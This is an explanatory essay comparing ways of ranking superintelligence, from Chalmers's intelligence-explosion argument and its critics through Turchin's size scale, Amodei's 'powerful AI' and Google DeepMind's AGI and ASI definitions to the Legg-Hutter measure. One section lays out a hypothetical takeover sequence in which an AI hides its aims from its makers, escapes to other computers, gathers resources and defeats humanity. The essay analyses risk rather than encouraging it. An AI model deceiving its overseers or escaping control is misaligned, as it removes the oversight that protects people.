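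The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking increases may approach a limit. Chalmers replied that this overlooks his definition, which requires every step to be at least δ. He is right about the logic, but the definition doesn't guarantee that machines meeting it will exist. In the halving example, δ is 10 points and the second machine is only 5.5 points better than the first, so there is an AI₁ but never an AI₂. The question is then whether the proportionality thesis is true. Chalmers agreed that his argument may depend largely on it, and regretted that none of the 26 commentaries had discussed it.

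Chalmers's own case for the thesis is brief. He suggests that a 10 per cent gain in relevant abilities would lead to many breakthroughs, so the next gain might well be larger. He compares Alan Turing with an average person. A fairly small difference in design ability meant that one could design a computer and the other "nothing of importance". He also thinks machines are unlikely to get stuck on one of the low hills in Kelly's landscape, because a designer can notice a promising distant region and leap to it.

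If returns did diminish, Chalmers would fall back on speed and numbers. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and reckons it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. That may be so, but he had stipulated that speed alone does not count as intelligence, so under his own definitions the being might not qualify as AI++, even though it would be just as powerful.

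### Replacing intelligence with particular abilities

The objection that minds can't be ranked in a single order also applies to arguments for an intelligence explosion. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seem to assume such an order without saying much about what intelligence is. Chalmers states the assumption explicitly, then shows how to make the argument without it.

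Chalmers replaces intelligence with two abilities, G and H. G must amplify itself, meaning that systems with more G can create systems with proportionately more still. H is an ability that people care about, and a large enough increase in G must always bring some increase in H. For example, G might be programming and H some kind of scientific reasoning. If people can write a program that programs better than they do, and the proportionality thesis holds for programming, then programming ability will explode and scientific reasoning will follow, though it may lag behind. If G grows by 10 per cent each generation, it increases a hundredfold after 49 generations. If a hundredfold gain in H takes a thousandfold gain in G, H needs 73 generations to increase as much.

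This version of the argument works even though minds have no single ranking, because a machine only has to beat people at making better programmers to start the process. But the conclusion covers only abilities that rise with G. Programming ability might grow explosively while the ability to settle wars stayed the same, so a system could be far above people in some respects and below them in others. The comparison with a mouse also stops working, because mice cannot program at all and so the distance between a mouse and a person cannot be measured.

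Chalmers adds that a designer can give a system an ability the designer lacks. For example, being good at design may not make a machine happy, but it may help the machine create happy ones.

### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Chalmers had hoped the proportionality thesis would get more attention, and the philosopher David Thorstad examined it in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He rejects the claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until they were several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person.

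He regards this as an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth seldom lasts. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model published in 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100, and the UN has since lowered that figure.

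Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find because the easy ones are found first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Keeping computer chips improving at their usual pace took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He argues that cleverer researchers would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problems rather than in whoever is working on them.

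Bottlenecks and physical limits are two further reasons for doubt. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a program but not the rest, the whole program can never run more than ten times faster. Mines, power stations and chip factories may be the parts that are hard to speed up. The smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers could classify some of these obstacles as defeaters and keep his conclusion, but they could still limit how intelligent the machines become.

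Thorstad's fifth reason is that performance grows more slowly than the resources used to achieve it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, computing power has grown exponentially while results have improved only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

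This reason is less solid than the others because it depends on the units. Ord observes that chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by ten each decade. Chalmers had similarly conceded that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version. Only the most extreme claim, that intelligence will grow to infinity by a certain date, avoids this problem, because, as Ord notes, the logarithm of the measure would also grow to infinity by that date.

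Thorstad's criticism of the Turing example is much stronger. The example is a single case from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that gains would continue over dozens of generations. It also concerns the wrong ability, because the thesis requires designers whose products are better designers. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and the machines he designed could not obviously design anything.

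Thorstad finds a similar gap in Bostrom's argument. Bostrom calculates how fast a system's intelligence rises by dividing the design effort applied to it by its "recalcitrance", the effort each unit of improvement takes. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. In Bostrom's fastest model, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so each doubling of intelligence quadruples the rate of improvement and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. His evidence is that computers have improved steadily under roughly constant effort. But if chip research grew eighteenfold, effort was not constant and recalcitrance was rising.

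### Harder problems and more researchers

The chip figures can also support the other side. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes chips about three million times as capable. If the chips had been doing the research themselves, with output proportional to their capability, the effort available would have grown about three-million-fold while the effort needed grew eighteenfold, and progress would have sped up enormously. This calculation ignores limits from factories, money and the size of atoms, and it treats a faster researcher as equivalent to many researchers. Still, it shows that the growing difficulty of finding ideas does not by itself rule out an explosion, since the researchers' ability might grow faster.

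Ord describes how recent economic models represent this. Let A be the efficiency of AI researchers running on a fixed stock of computers, so that doubling A in effect doubles the workforce. The parameter λ (lambda) is lower the more researchers duplicate each other's work, and β (beta) is higher the faster ideas get harder to find. The percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A raised to the power λ − β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 23 per cent. If β is 1 instead, each doubling lowers it by about 13 per cent. Researchers could in principle measure both parameters, but they can't measure the proportionality thesis as Chalmers worded it.

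Ord points out that this is a model of a labour explosion. The machines become cheaper to run, and so more numerous, but no more intelligent. A society of AIs could therefore go through the whole process without containing an AI+.

Several other writers have answered the sceptics by defending a weaker claim. *Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author, distinguishes a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* argues that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that it is credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI systems in ways that matter for safety.

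This seems the right response to Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence, because a more modest claim needs less evidence. But it makes the scale less useful, since an explosion that ended after a threefold gain could be dangerous without producing any AI++ system.

Thorstad accepts that some arguments for catastrophe don't depend on explosive growth, but thinks their proponents then have more to prove. Slower progress gives rivals and governments time to react, and less powerful machines may be unable to destroy humanity. If the danger is also further off, safety work on today's systems may not apply to later ones.

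### How long the climb would take

The induction is over generations of AI and does not specify how long each one takes. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 years at one year per generation. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, as in the speed explosion, the same increase takes less than four years. Chalmers therefore needs an extra premise to justify "soon after", and he suggests that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than brains.

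Ord argues that the time per generation matters more than the size of each gain. However large the gains, ability can reach infinity by a given date only if the generations shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit before it. He thinks that very unlikely, because training a model or building a chip factory takes some minimum time. In the halving example, a minimum of one month per generation would stretch the climb from under four years to about seven and a half. Ord guesses that growth would accelerate while the generations were getting shorter, settle into a fast exponential when they could shrink no further, and finally level off, possibly well below the limits of possible intelligence.

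Chance makes the date of an intelligence explosion harder to predict. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models improvements as arriving at random, but more often as ability rises. If each improvement raises ability by the same percentage, an explosion is certain in the model, but its timing remains uncertain relative to the time left, even shortly before it happens.

### What a cause adds to a ranking

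Chalmers argues that AI+ would lead to AI++ because the minds on each tier would design the minds on the next. A ranking alone gives no reason to expect this progression. Because his claim is causal, people can look for early signs of it, above all whether each generation of AI contributes more to designing its successor than the last one did. The AI Futures Project has since assigned speeds to steps of this kind.

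A takeoff depends on a system's ability to design better systems, so it need not begin at a boundary between tiers. Chalmers notes that it could start below the human level if a less intelligent system were able to improve itself. A machine might also surpass every human by most measures but be poor at designing machines, in which case it would not start a takeoff.

Chalmers expects the values of each generation to constrain those of the next, because each generation chooses what to build. If people create machines that value scientific progress, those machines' distant successors may value it too. In Orion's Arm, by contrast, ascending to a new level tends to disrupt a mind's goals. Chalmers does not rule out that AI+ or AI++ might be so foreign that describing them as having values makes no sense.

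Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation is the most likely obstacle to getting from AI to AI++. People may decide not to build AI+, and an AI+ may conclude that creating a more intelligent successor would be against its interests. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might prevent such machines, most thought it would not, because it would fear that another country would build them first. A single AI+ that greatly valued creating its successors might be enough to restart the process. Chalmers thinks it would probably succeed if it were the first AI+, but otherwise existing AI+ systems might stop it.

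## Turchin's seven sizes of superintelligence and where danger begins

Chalmers's argument covers how one machine might lead to a more intelligent one, but not how powerful a machine would have to be to be dangerous. Alexey Turchin, who writes about global catastrophes, addresses that question in *Sizes of superintelligence*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. He ranks seven levels, mainly by how much work a system can do and how many resources it uses.

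| Level | Turchin's description | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above human | Ability compared with a person's |
| 2 | Google size | Ability compared with a company's |
| 3 | A hundred years of humanity's performance in one year | Rate of work |
| 4 | The equivalent of all biological evolution in one year | Rate of work |
| 5 | A "Jupiter brain" with a billion past simulations | Hardware and what it runs |
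| 6 | A galactic brain | Hardware |
| 7 | An IQ of 3^3^3 | A test score |

This list ranks systems by what they can do, regardless of how they think. One brilliant mind, one very fast mind and a crowd of ordinary minds would each reach level 2 if it could do what Google does. Outsiders could therefore check the lower levels by comparing results.

The unit keeps changing at the higher levels. A computer as big as Jupiter might achieve less than Google if it ran a poor program, so a system with level 5 hardware need not work at the rate of level 3. (Orion's Arm's *Toposophic Level and Brain Size* also pairs levels with kinds of brain, but in that fiction a large brain is never enough by itself.) Level 7 is an IQ of 3^3^3, which by the usual convention is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. Such a score has no clear meaning, because IQ ranks people against one another and a score of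 200 already corresponds to about one person in 76 billion, many more people than are alive.

One reader asked what level 4 meant, and said that the raw computation in evolution would probably need something close to a Jupiter brain. On that reading, levels 4 and 5 would be nearly the same. The reader guessed that Turchin meant a detailed simulation of evolution. Turchin said he had meant something like that, but could reduce the claim to creating something as complex as the human body, since simulating billions of other species would be redundant. The reduced claim is easier to test, but it defines the level by a single achievement instead of an amount of work, and nobody knows how much work that achievement takes. A designer who could start from living human cells might need far less work than evolution did.

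### What each size would need

Turchin adds that each level requires a minimum of code, memory and energy. He applies this to an AI that escapes onto the internet, and he puts such an AI between levels 1 and 2. With its limited computing power, it would struggle to model a nanobot, a molecular-scale machine, from first principles.

Turchin gives no figures, and a rough calculation for level 3 suggests how uncertain they would be. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so eight billion brains use 160 gigawatts. A machine that did a hundred years of humanity's thinking in one year, at the brain's efficiency, would need 16,000 gigawatts, or roughly four-fifths of the world's current rate of energy use. But most people's thinking does not go into research. If only the thinking of the world's ten million or so researchers counted, the machine would need 20 gigawatts, about the output of twenty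 large power stations. Less efficient hardware would raise both figures, and better programs would lower them.

So any particular design may well need a minimum amount of computing power to be dangerous, but that minimum falls as designs improve. We could work out the limits of what an escaped AI could do from its computing power only if we also knew how well it used that power.

### Where Turchin draws the line

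According to Turchin, existential risks appear between levels 2 and 3. Google's parent company, the comparison for level 2, employs nearly 200,000 people. Level 3, a hundred years of humanity's work done in one year, is like 800 billion people working. By headcount, level 3 is about four million times as large as level 2. Headcount is a crude measure, but even a large correction would leave a wide gap, and precautions that contained a system near level 2 might be useless for one near level 3.

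Turchin also puts the ability to design nanobots above level 3. Nanobots are a standard weapon in stories of AI takeover, but on his scale AI becomes dangerous before it can design them, so the initial danger must come from something else.

His academic work describes dangers at much lower levels. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sort catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and by whose actions cause them. Narrow AI is good only at particular tasks, young AI is slightly above the human level, and mature AI has taken over the Earth. Even for narrow AI, they list swarms of killer drones, dangerous biotechnology, and computer viruses sophisticated enough to spread through robots and weapons worldwide. They count only catastrophes that would end civilisation or the human species, so these dangers are too severe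 for the forum post to leave out.

The two classifications are compatible if the line in the forum post marks the point at which an AI could destroy humanity mostly on its own. A narrow system usually needs a human attacker, a careless operator or large numbers of vulnerable machines. Turchin and Denkenberger also expect the danger to peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment when AI gains global power, then decline, which would mean that a higher level is not always more dangerous.

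### A takeover argument step by step

Turchin calls the size of a superintelligence a hidden assumption in AI safety. Someone picturing a clever hacker may dismiss a takeover, while someone picturing a mind the size of a planet may think it unavoidable. The table breaks a typical takeover argument into steps. Turchin gives sizes only for the escaped AI and the nanobot, and the other sizes are rough guesses.

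| What the AI must do | Size it seems to need | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hide its aims from its makers | Level 1 or below | Ordinary people deceive one another |
| Escape to other computers | About level 1 | Skilled hackers break into computers |
| Gather money, computers and helpers | Levels 1 to 2 | Companies and criminal gangs do so |
| Defeat humanity with a pandemic or nuclear war | Perhaps level 2 | The means already exist or soon may |
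| Defeat humanity with nanobots | Above level 3 | Nobody knows how to build them |
| Keep running without people | Perhaps level 3 | It needs power stations, mines and chip factories |

A sceptic thinking of level 1 can accept the first two steps and reasonably reject the last two, while someone thinking of level 5 will find every step easy to accept. Both may be right about the system they have in mind.

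*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* accepts that there may be easier ways to kill nearly everyone, such as pandemics or nuclear war, but points out that most of them would leave the AI with no way to get more chips or power, which it would need to survive. An AI that did not care about surviving could ignore this problem. So could an AI no larger than the first, in a world where people had already automated the mines and factories.

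The same post argues that even a superintelligence could not get nanobots right on the first attempt. If that is because it can learn some facts about molecules only by experiment, the AI also needs laboratories and time, and a higher place on Turchin's scale might not help much.

An AI also doesn't need to start at the size needed for the hardest step. It could escape at level 1, grow to level 2 by running copies of itself on stolen or rented computers, and reach level 3 much later. People who expect this growth to take days will worry about a level 1 system almost as much as about a level 5 one. If people named the size they have in mind, they would find that they also disagree about the speed of takeoff.

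### Overwhelming superintelligence

Another LessWrong contributor proposed the term "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI that is vastly more intelligent than humanity as a whole. By then some people were using "superintelligence" for systems that were very good at certain coding tasks but easily lost focus. The contributor thought it hopeless to defend a short, attractive word against looser uses, and preferred a clumsy term that nobody else would want. The new term resembles Bostrom's "strong superintelligence", but is meant specifically for systems that could outthink humanity strategically, and whose aims would therefore do extreme damage if they were even slightly wrong.

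Some readers wanted to keep the plain term "superintelligence", which is already usually defined as something far beyond the best human minds. Another reader agreed about the older meaning but thought marketing was weakening it, so a separate term was needed. Others objected to the word "overwhelming" because whether an AI overwhelms us depends on how well the world resists as well as on the AI's intelligence.

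Suppose humanity could bring 100 units of effort to a conflict, but is so divided or slow to notice that it brings only 5. An AI with 10 units would win, although it is far weaker than humanity. If better monitoring and agreements between governments raised humanity's effort to 20, the same AI would lose, even though its intelligence had not changed. One reader therefore suggested the term "takeover-capable AI", which describes the danger directly.

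The contributor who proposed the term thought this dependence on the world was an advantage, because people can avoid being overwhelmed either by not building AI beyond a certain power or by making civilisation harder to defeat. That is a good reason to study resistance, but this dependence also means that "overwhelming" does not name a tier of minds. A system could become overwhelming overnight if an army gave it control of the army's weapons. Turchin's line between levels 2 and 3 likewise depends on how well defended the world is.

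There may be a higher threshold that depends much less on the world. In the discussion, a reader suggested that controlling an AI becomes basically hopeless at some level of ability. Below that level, defences decide the outcome. The same reader distinguished AIs that nobody can control from AIs that could build uncontrollable ones. Denying the second kind the computers and freedom to build a successor might keep them safe, but it would not contain the first kind.

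Assessing systems one by one can also hide a danger. A million moderately superintelligent AIs might each be harmless alone, but if they can coordinate, it makes sense to compare the whole group with the part of humanity that can coordinate against them. Some serious dangers don't require an AI that can beat humanity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists AI takeover, takeover by the people who control a superintelligence, and new destructive technologies. An obedient AI could make either of the last two possible, perhaps well before any AI could win a war against everyone.

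### The argument over Dario Amodei

*Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, also on LessWrong, is about Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. It defines "believing in superintelligence" as believing both that intelligence beyond the human level greatly increases the power to steer the world and that building systems with that intelligence is practical. Several readers replied that Amodei obviously believes in superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, and merely expects it to have less effect. The author conceded that the definition did not clearly exclude what Amodei describes, but insisted that Amodei had something different in mind.

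In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei defines "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, and sums it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such an AI would already exceed any individual human. He argues that it would not change everything within days, because experiments take time and intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He expects it to bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years.

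Amodei comes close to discussing Turchin's level 3. He is open to a thousand years of biological progress in five to ten years, which averages at least a hundred years per year, but he is "very skeptical that we can get 100 years in 1 year". He explains the difference by an unavoidable delay in research. Suppose each discovery needs four year-long experiments in sequence, but any number of projects can run in parallel. The first three years would then produce no finished discoveries, and the fourth could produce centuries' worth of progress. Amodei therefore rejects level 3 for the first year, but not as an average over a decade.

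In a footnote, Amodei writes that powerful AI will probably help create still more powerful AI, but that other limits will make the effect smaller than people imagine. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* complained that he still seems to picture a million AIs slightly smarter than the smartest people for five to ten years, without explaining why they wouldn't become radically smarter. One reason to expect that they would, according to *The Problem*, is that giving an AI ten times as much computing power can be as simple as connecting ten times as many chips, whereas human brains have to fit through the birth canal.

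The disagreement is therefore over what the extra intelligence would achieve. In an interview quoted by readers of *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, Amodei doubts that a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses at tasks such as curing diseases. He says intelligence far above the human level is useful in chess, but in medicine somebody has to try things out and comply with the law. One reader objected that human brains all weigh about three pounds and use about 20 watts, yet people differ greatly in what they achieve, so the point of diminishing returns is probably far away. That is some evidence against a ceiling just above the best human, but differences among people don't show how much more a mind a thousand times as able would achieve.

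Amodei's limits would also slow a hostile AI less than one developing medicines. A hostile AI would still have to wait for experiments, but not for patients' consent or a regulator's approval. The maximum rate Amodei has in mind applies to changing our society "in a human and humane way". In the same interview, he says that an AI that didn't have to care about humans might go to Mars and build its own society with automated factories.

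In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei treats powerful AI as already enough to raise concerns for civilisation. Fortune (2026) reported that he thinks it could arrive within one to two years and may pose the most serious national security threat in a century. A country of 100 million geniuses has about 500 times as many minds as Google has employees. If each one thinks a hundred times faster than a person, the top of Amodei's range for current systems, together they do the work of ten billion people, or one eightieth of level 3. Amodei's threshold therefore lies between levels 2 and 3, where Turchin also puts the start of existential risk.

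Readers nevertheless disagree about whether Amodei's "powerful AI" is superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* treats the two terms in passing as synonyms, while the LessWrong author thinks Amodei doesn't believe in superintelligence at all. Turchin's scale is rough, but a size on it would have been more informative than either "powerful AI" or "superintelligence".

### Better minds or better equipment

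Some critics think "superintelligence" is the wrong word for all of these sizes. They point out that people who explain why machines will surpass us usually mention speed, memory, copying and instant sharing of knowledge. The critics consider these better equipment rather than a higher kind of intelligence, just as a crane lifts more than a person but does not perform a higher kind of lifting. One critic argues that intelligence consists of exactly eight ways of dealing with conflicting demands and incomplete information, so a machine could become better at all eight but never find a ninth.

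This describes much of Turchin's scale quite well. A company of ordinary minds could reach level 2, and the definition of level 3 doesn't require a new form of thought. It works less well as a general account of intelligence, because a better method can make a huge difference with the same equipment. Finding a name in an unsorted list of a billion takes 500 million steps on average. If the list is in alphabetical order, a searcher who goes to the middle, discards the wrong half and repeats needs only about 30. A searcher who checked the names one by one would have to work nearly 17 million times faster to keep up.

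The critic can reply that searching by halves is not beyond human intelligence, because anyone can learn it. That is true, but it changes the question to whether people could learn every method a machine might discover, which the list of eight does not settle. Engineers can build any digital circuit from a single type of component, the NAND gate, yet a pocket calculator and a chess computer built this way can do very different things. Even if all thinking has the same eight ingredients, some arrangements of them may be too large or intricate for a human mind to follow.

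The answer may depend on the field. In *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, Davidmanheim distinguishes a superintelligence with bounded abilities from one that can grow until it is impossible to understand. People can mostly follow the games of superhuman chess programs. The rules of a board game limit how strange a good move can be, but nobody has shown that science or politics has a similar limit.

The critics accept that a badly directed system with an ordinary kind of mind could still do terrible damage if it ran a power grid and acted in milliseconds. They hope its faults would be familiar, so people could study them in advance.

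If reaching level 3 always took a vast amount of hardware, governments could watch for danger by looking for the power stations and chip factories it needed. But if better methods can replace most of that hardware, a machine could cross Turchin's line inside a building that inspectors had already approved.

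## Google DeepMind's scale, from human level to the theoretical limit

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published two scales. The first, from 2023, puts every superhuman system on a single top level. The second, from 2026, runs from the median person to a mathematical limit that no real machine can reach.

### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and seven co-authors, ranks AI systems by how many people they outperform.

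| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Generality is a second axis, so each level has a narrow and a general version. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scale, listing spelling checkers such as Grammarly as expert narrow systems and AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as a virtuoso narrow system. General systems such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard ranked much lower, as "Emerging AGI", because their performance was uneven, although they covered nearly every subject. The conference version,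 *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), also grades autonomy, separately from ability.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, thought two values for generality were too few and proposed five, based on how many kinds of task a system masters. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents their proposal alongside that of Morris and her co-authors, who instead grade how well a system does its tasks.

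The bigger problem for ranking superintelligences is that percentiles cannot distinguish between systems that outperform every human. The fastest sprinters reach about 44 kilometres an hour, so a racehorse at 70 and an airliner at 900 would get the same rank on a scale based on the share of people they outrun. Legg and Hutter (2007) foresaw this problem in *Universal Intelligence*. They wanted an absolute measure because IQ compares a person with a group, while some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the group of machines would keep changing as technology improved. Shane Legg later co-wrote both of Google DeepMind's scales.

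It is also hard to confirm that a machine has reached the top level. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a follow-up from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing ten mental faculties, among them memory, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing each system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. The highest profile they describe is the 99th percentile on all ten. They considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. If a machine beat all 1,000 people in a random sample, we could be 95 per cent confident only that no more than about 0.3 per cent of the population, or three million people in every billion, would beat it.

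The choice of sample also matters at the lower levels of the scale. Most adults cannot translate Finnish at all, so a poor translation program would beat the median adult but fall far short of the median translator. Morris and colleagues compare machines with skilled adults, while Burnell and colleagues compare them with secondary-school leavers, so "50th percentile" means different things in the two papers.

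### Ten years of work by tens of thousands of experts

The 2026 report *From AGI to ASI* starts at the middle of the old scale. Genewein and colleagues equate AGI with "Competent AGI", which they take to mean roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because today's models already are at some.

Google DeepMind's scale defines an ASI as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology and knowledge of 2010. It would also have to finish at least ten times sooner, and do this on virtually all tasks that people care about. The standard is the best result the group could achieve however it organized the work, including by leaving the job to one member. For a task like writing a sonnet, the system would therefore probably have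 to beat the best poet's work, rather than a poem the whole group wrote together.

This standard is demanding, but a rough calculation puts it surprisingly low on Turchin's scale. Thirty thousand experts working for ten years do 300,000 years of work, so a machine that did as much in one year would match the pace of 300,000 experts, or about one and a half times the workforce of Google's parent company. That puts it near Turchin's level 2 and far below his level 3, which corresponds to 800 billion people. Google DeepMind's ASI could therefore fall well short of the size at which Turchin thinks existential risk begins, though he may have set that threshold too high.

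### Why the comparison uses 2010 technology

The date solves a problem with every scale defined by human performance. People become more capable as their tools and education improve, so the human level keeps rising. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A club player with a modern chess program could beat Deep Blue easily. If "human performance" includes whatever tools people have at the time, Deep Blue has gone from superhuman to subhuman without changing.

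Genewein and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which people may use any technology they can invent. People could then match an ASI on any task by building an ASI and asking it to do the task, so nothing could count as superhuman. They think ten years with 2010 technology is too little to do this, so their limits avoid the problem. Fixing the year also keeps the comparison the same however much people's tools improve. Bostrom's threshold for collective superintelligence, by contrast, rises as existing companies and research groups improve.

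However, nobody can run the comparison, because we cannot assemble thirty thousand experts, take away everything invented since 2010 and wait ten years. The report acknowledges that such a test would be completely impractical, and that people given an ASI might not recognise it if they used it only for mundane tasks. The definition describes the intended level of ability unusually clearly, but applying it mostly requires informed guesses about what such a group would have achieved.

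### When people can no longer help

Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. This definition does not require a fixed year, because it compares the system's performance with and without human help.

They reject it for two reasons. The first is that it sets a higher bar, perhaps much higher, because people might still add something useful to machines already far beyond any unaided group. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some measure, the best human organisation scores 20, and the two together score 130. The machine scores five times as high as the organisation but fails the test because people still improve the result. The second reason is that the name is misleading. Even if people could add no useful thinking, they would still be needed to use the machine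 to produce things that people find worthwhile, so they would be far from obsolete.

The definition would also mix up a machine's ability with how hard its methods are to understand, which a ranking by ability should keep separate. How much people can add to a machine's work depends on whether they understand what it is doing. A machine with very strange methods might pass the test at a fairly modest level of ability because nobody could find a way to help it, while a more capable machine that explained itself well might fail.

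### The missing tiers

Many kinds of machine could fall between the level of a median person and that of a whole research field working for ten years. One is Chalmers's AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Another is a system that performs at expert level in every field but never above it. Genewein and colleagues say this second system would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI. They define no separate tier for it because they don't need one for their report.

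Google DeepMind's researchers have a fair reason to leave the gap between these levels undivided. They want to study how AI might get from a clearly human level to a clearly superhuman one, so the two levels only need to be far apart. They also believe that intelligence varies continuously, which would make any extra line a convention. But people who have to decide when to restrict a machine need lines even on a continuum, just as countries need speed limits although speed varies continuously. Most of the decisions about dangerous AI may have to be made while AI is between these two levels.

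### The Legg-Hutter measure

The belief in a continuum rests on the absolute measure that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. They wanted one that would apply to people, dogs, flies and chatbots alike, and they based it on the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

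The symbols have the following meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses its actions.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. It might be a maze, a chess opponent or a stock market.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) notes that the measure includes only environments whose rewards add up to less than one, which makes results comparable.
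- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, spells this out as the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it on a chosen reference computer.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that needs a ten-bit program has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that needs a twenty-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. An agent therefore does best by looking for simple explanations before complicated ones.

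Legg and Hutter used rewards because nobody can explain a goal to a rat, or to a machine that may not understand language. Experimenters train rats with food, and the formula likewise relies on rewards for every agent. Legg and Hutter acknowledge a drawback, which is that an agent may do badly either because it cannot perform a task or because it never worked out what the task was.

Suppose there are only three environments, with programs one, two and three bits long.

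| Environment | Weight | A's reward | B's reward | A's weighted reward | B's weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Second | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.125 | 0.15 |
| Third | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0125 | 0.1125 |
| Total | | | | 0.5875 | 0.5125 |

Agent A ranks higher because it does well in the simplest environment, although B does better in the other two. If the weights are reversed, so that the third environment is the simplest, A scores 0.2875 and B scores 0.6625.

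Two agents can also earn the same score with very different abilities. An agent that earned 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 in the three environments would score exactly 0.5875 with the original weights, the same as A. But it would perform fairly evenly across all three, while A is excellent in one and nearly useless in another.

### Which environments are simple?

Reversing the weights is legitimate because a program's complexity depends on the reference computer. A program that plays chess is fairly long on an ordinary computer, but it could be one bit long on a computer with a built-in chess instruction.

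Mathematicians' partial answer is that changing the reference computer changes complexities by no more than a fixed number of bits, because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translation program. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that this is enough for prediction. A predictor that starts with odd assumptions makes a limited number of extra mistakes and then recovers, because it sees the right answer after each prediction.

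An agent that acts may never recover from a wrong assumption. If it assumes that opening a certain door leads to disaster, it will not open the door and will never find out that it was wrong. The fixed number of bits also affects the ranking. In the example above, a change of two bits in two of the environments puts B ahead of A.

Hibbard showed that for any environment, there is a reference computer that makes performance in that environment decide almost the whole score. With a suitable choice, universal intelligence would in effect be skill at noughts and crosses. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), which Hutter himself co-wrote with Jan Leike, shows that changing the reference computer can give the theoretically perfect agent almost the lowest possible score and any ordinary program almost the highest.

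One remedy is to pick a natural reference computer. Legg and Hutter suggested one with as few internal states as possible. Others have proposed one that other computers can easily imitate, but then somebody has to choose those other computers, which raises the same problem. A comparison is entirely safe only when one agent does better than the other in every environment, because it then ranks higher whatever the weights, as in the partial order discussed earlier.

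*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) raises another objection, that the simplest problems count for too much. An environment that needs a thirty-bit program can contribute at most about a billionth to the score, and thirty bits is too little to store even a four-letter word as ordinary computer text. The problems that would distinguish a superintelligence from a clever person presumably need much longer programs. The superintelligence could therefore be able to do far more in our world than the person and still score only slightly higher.

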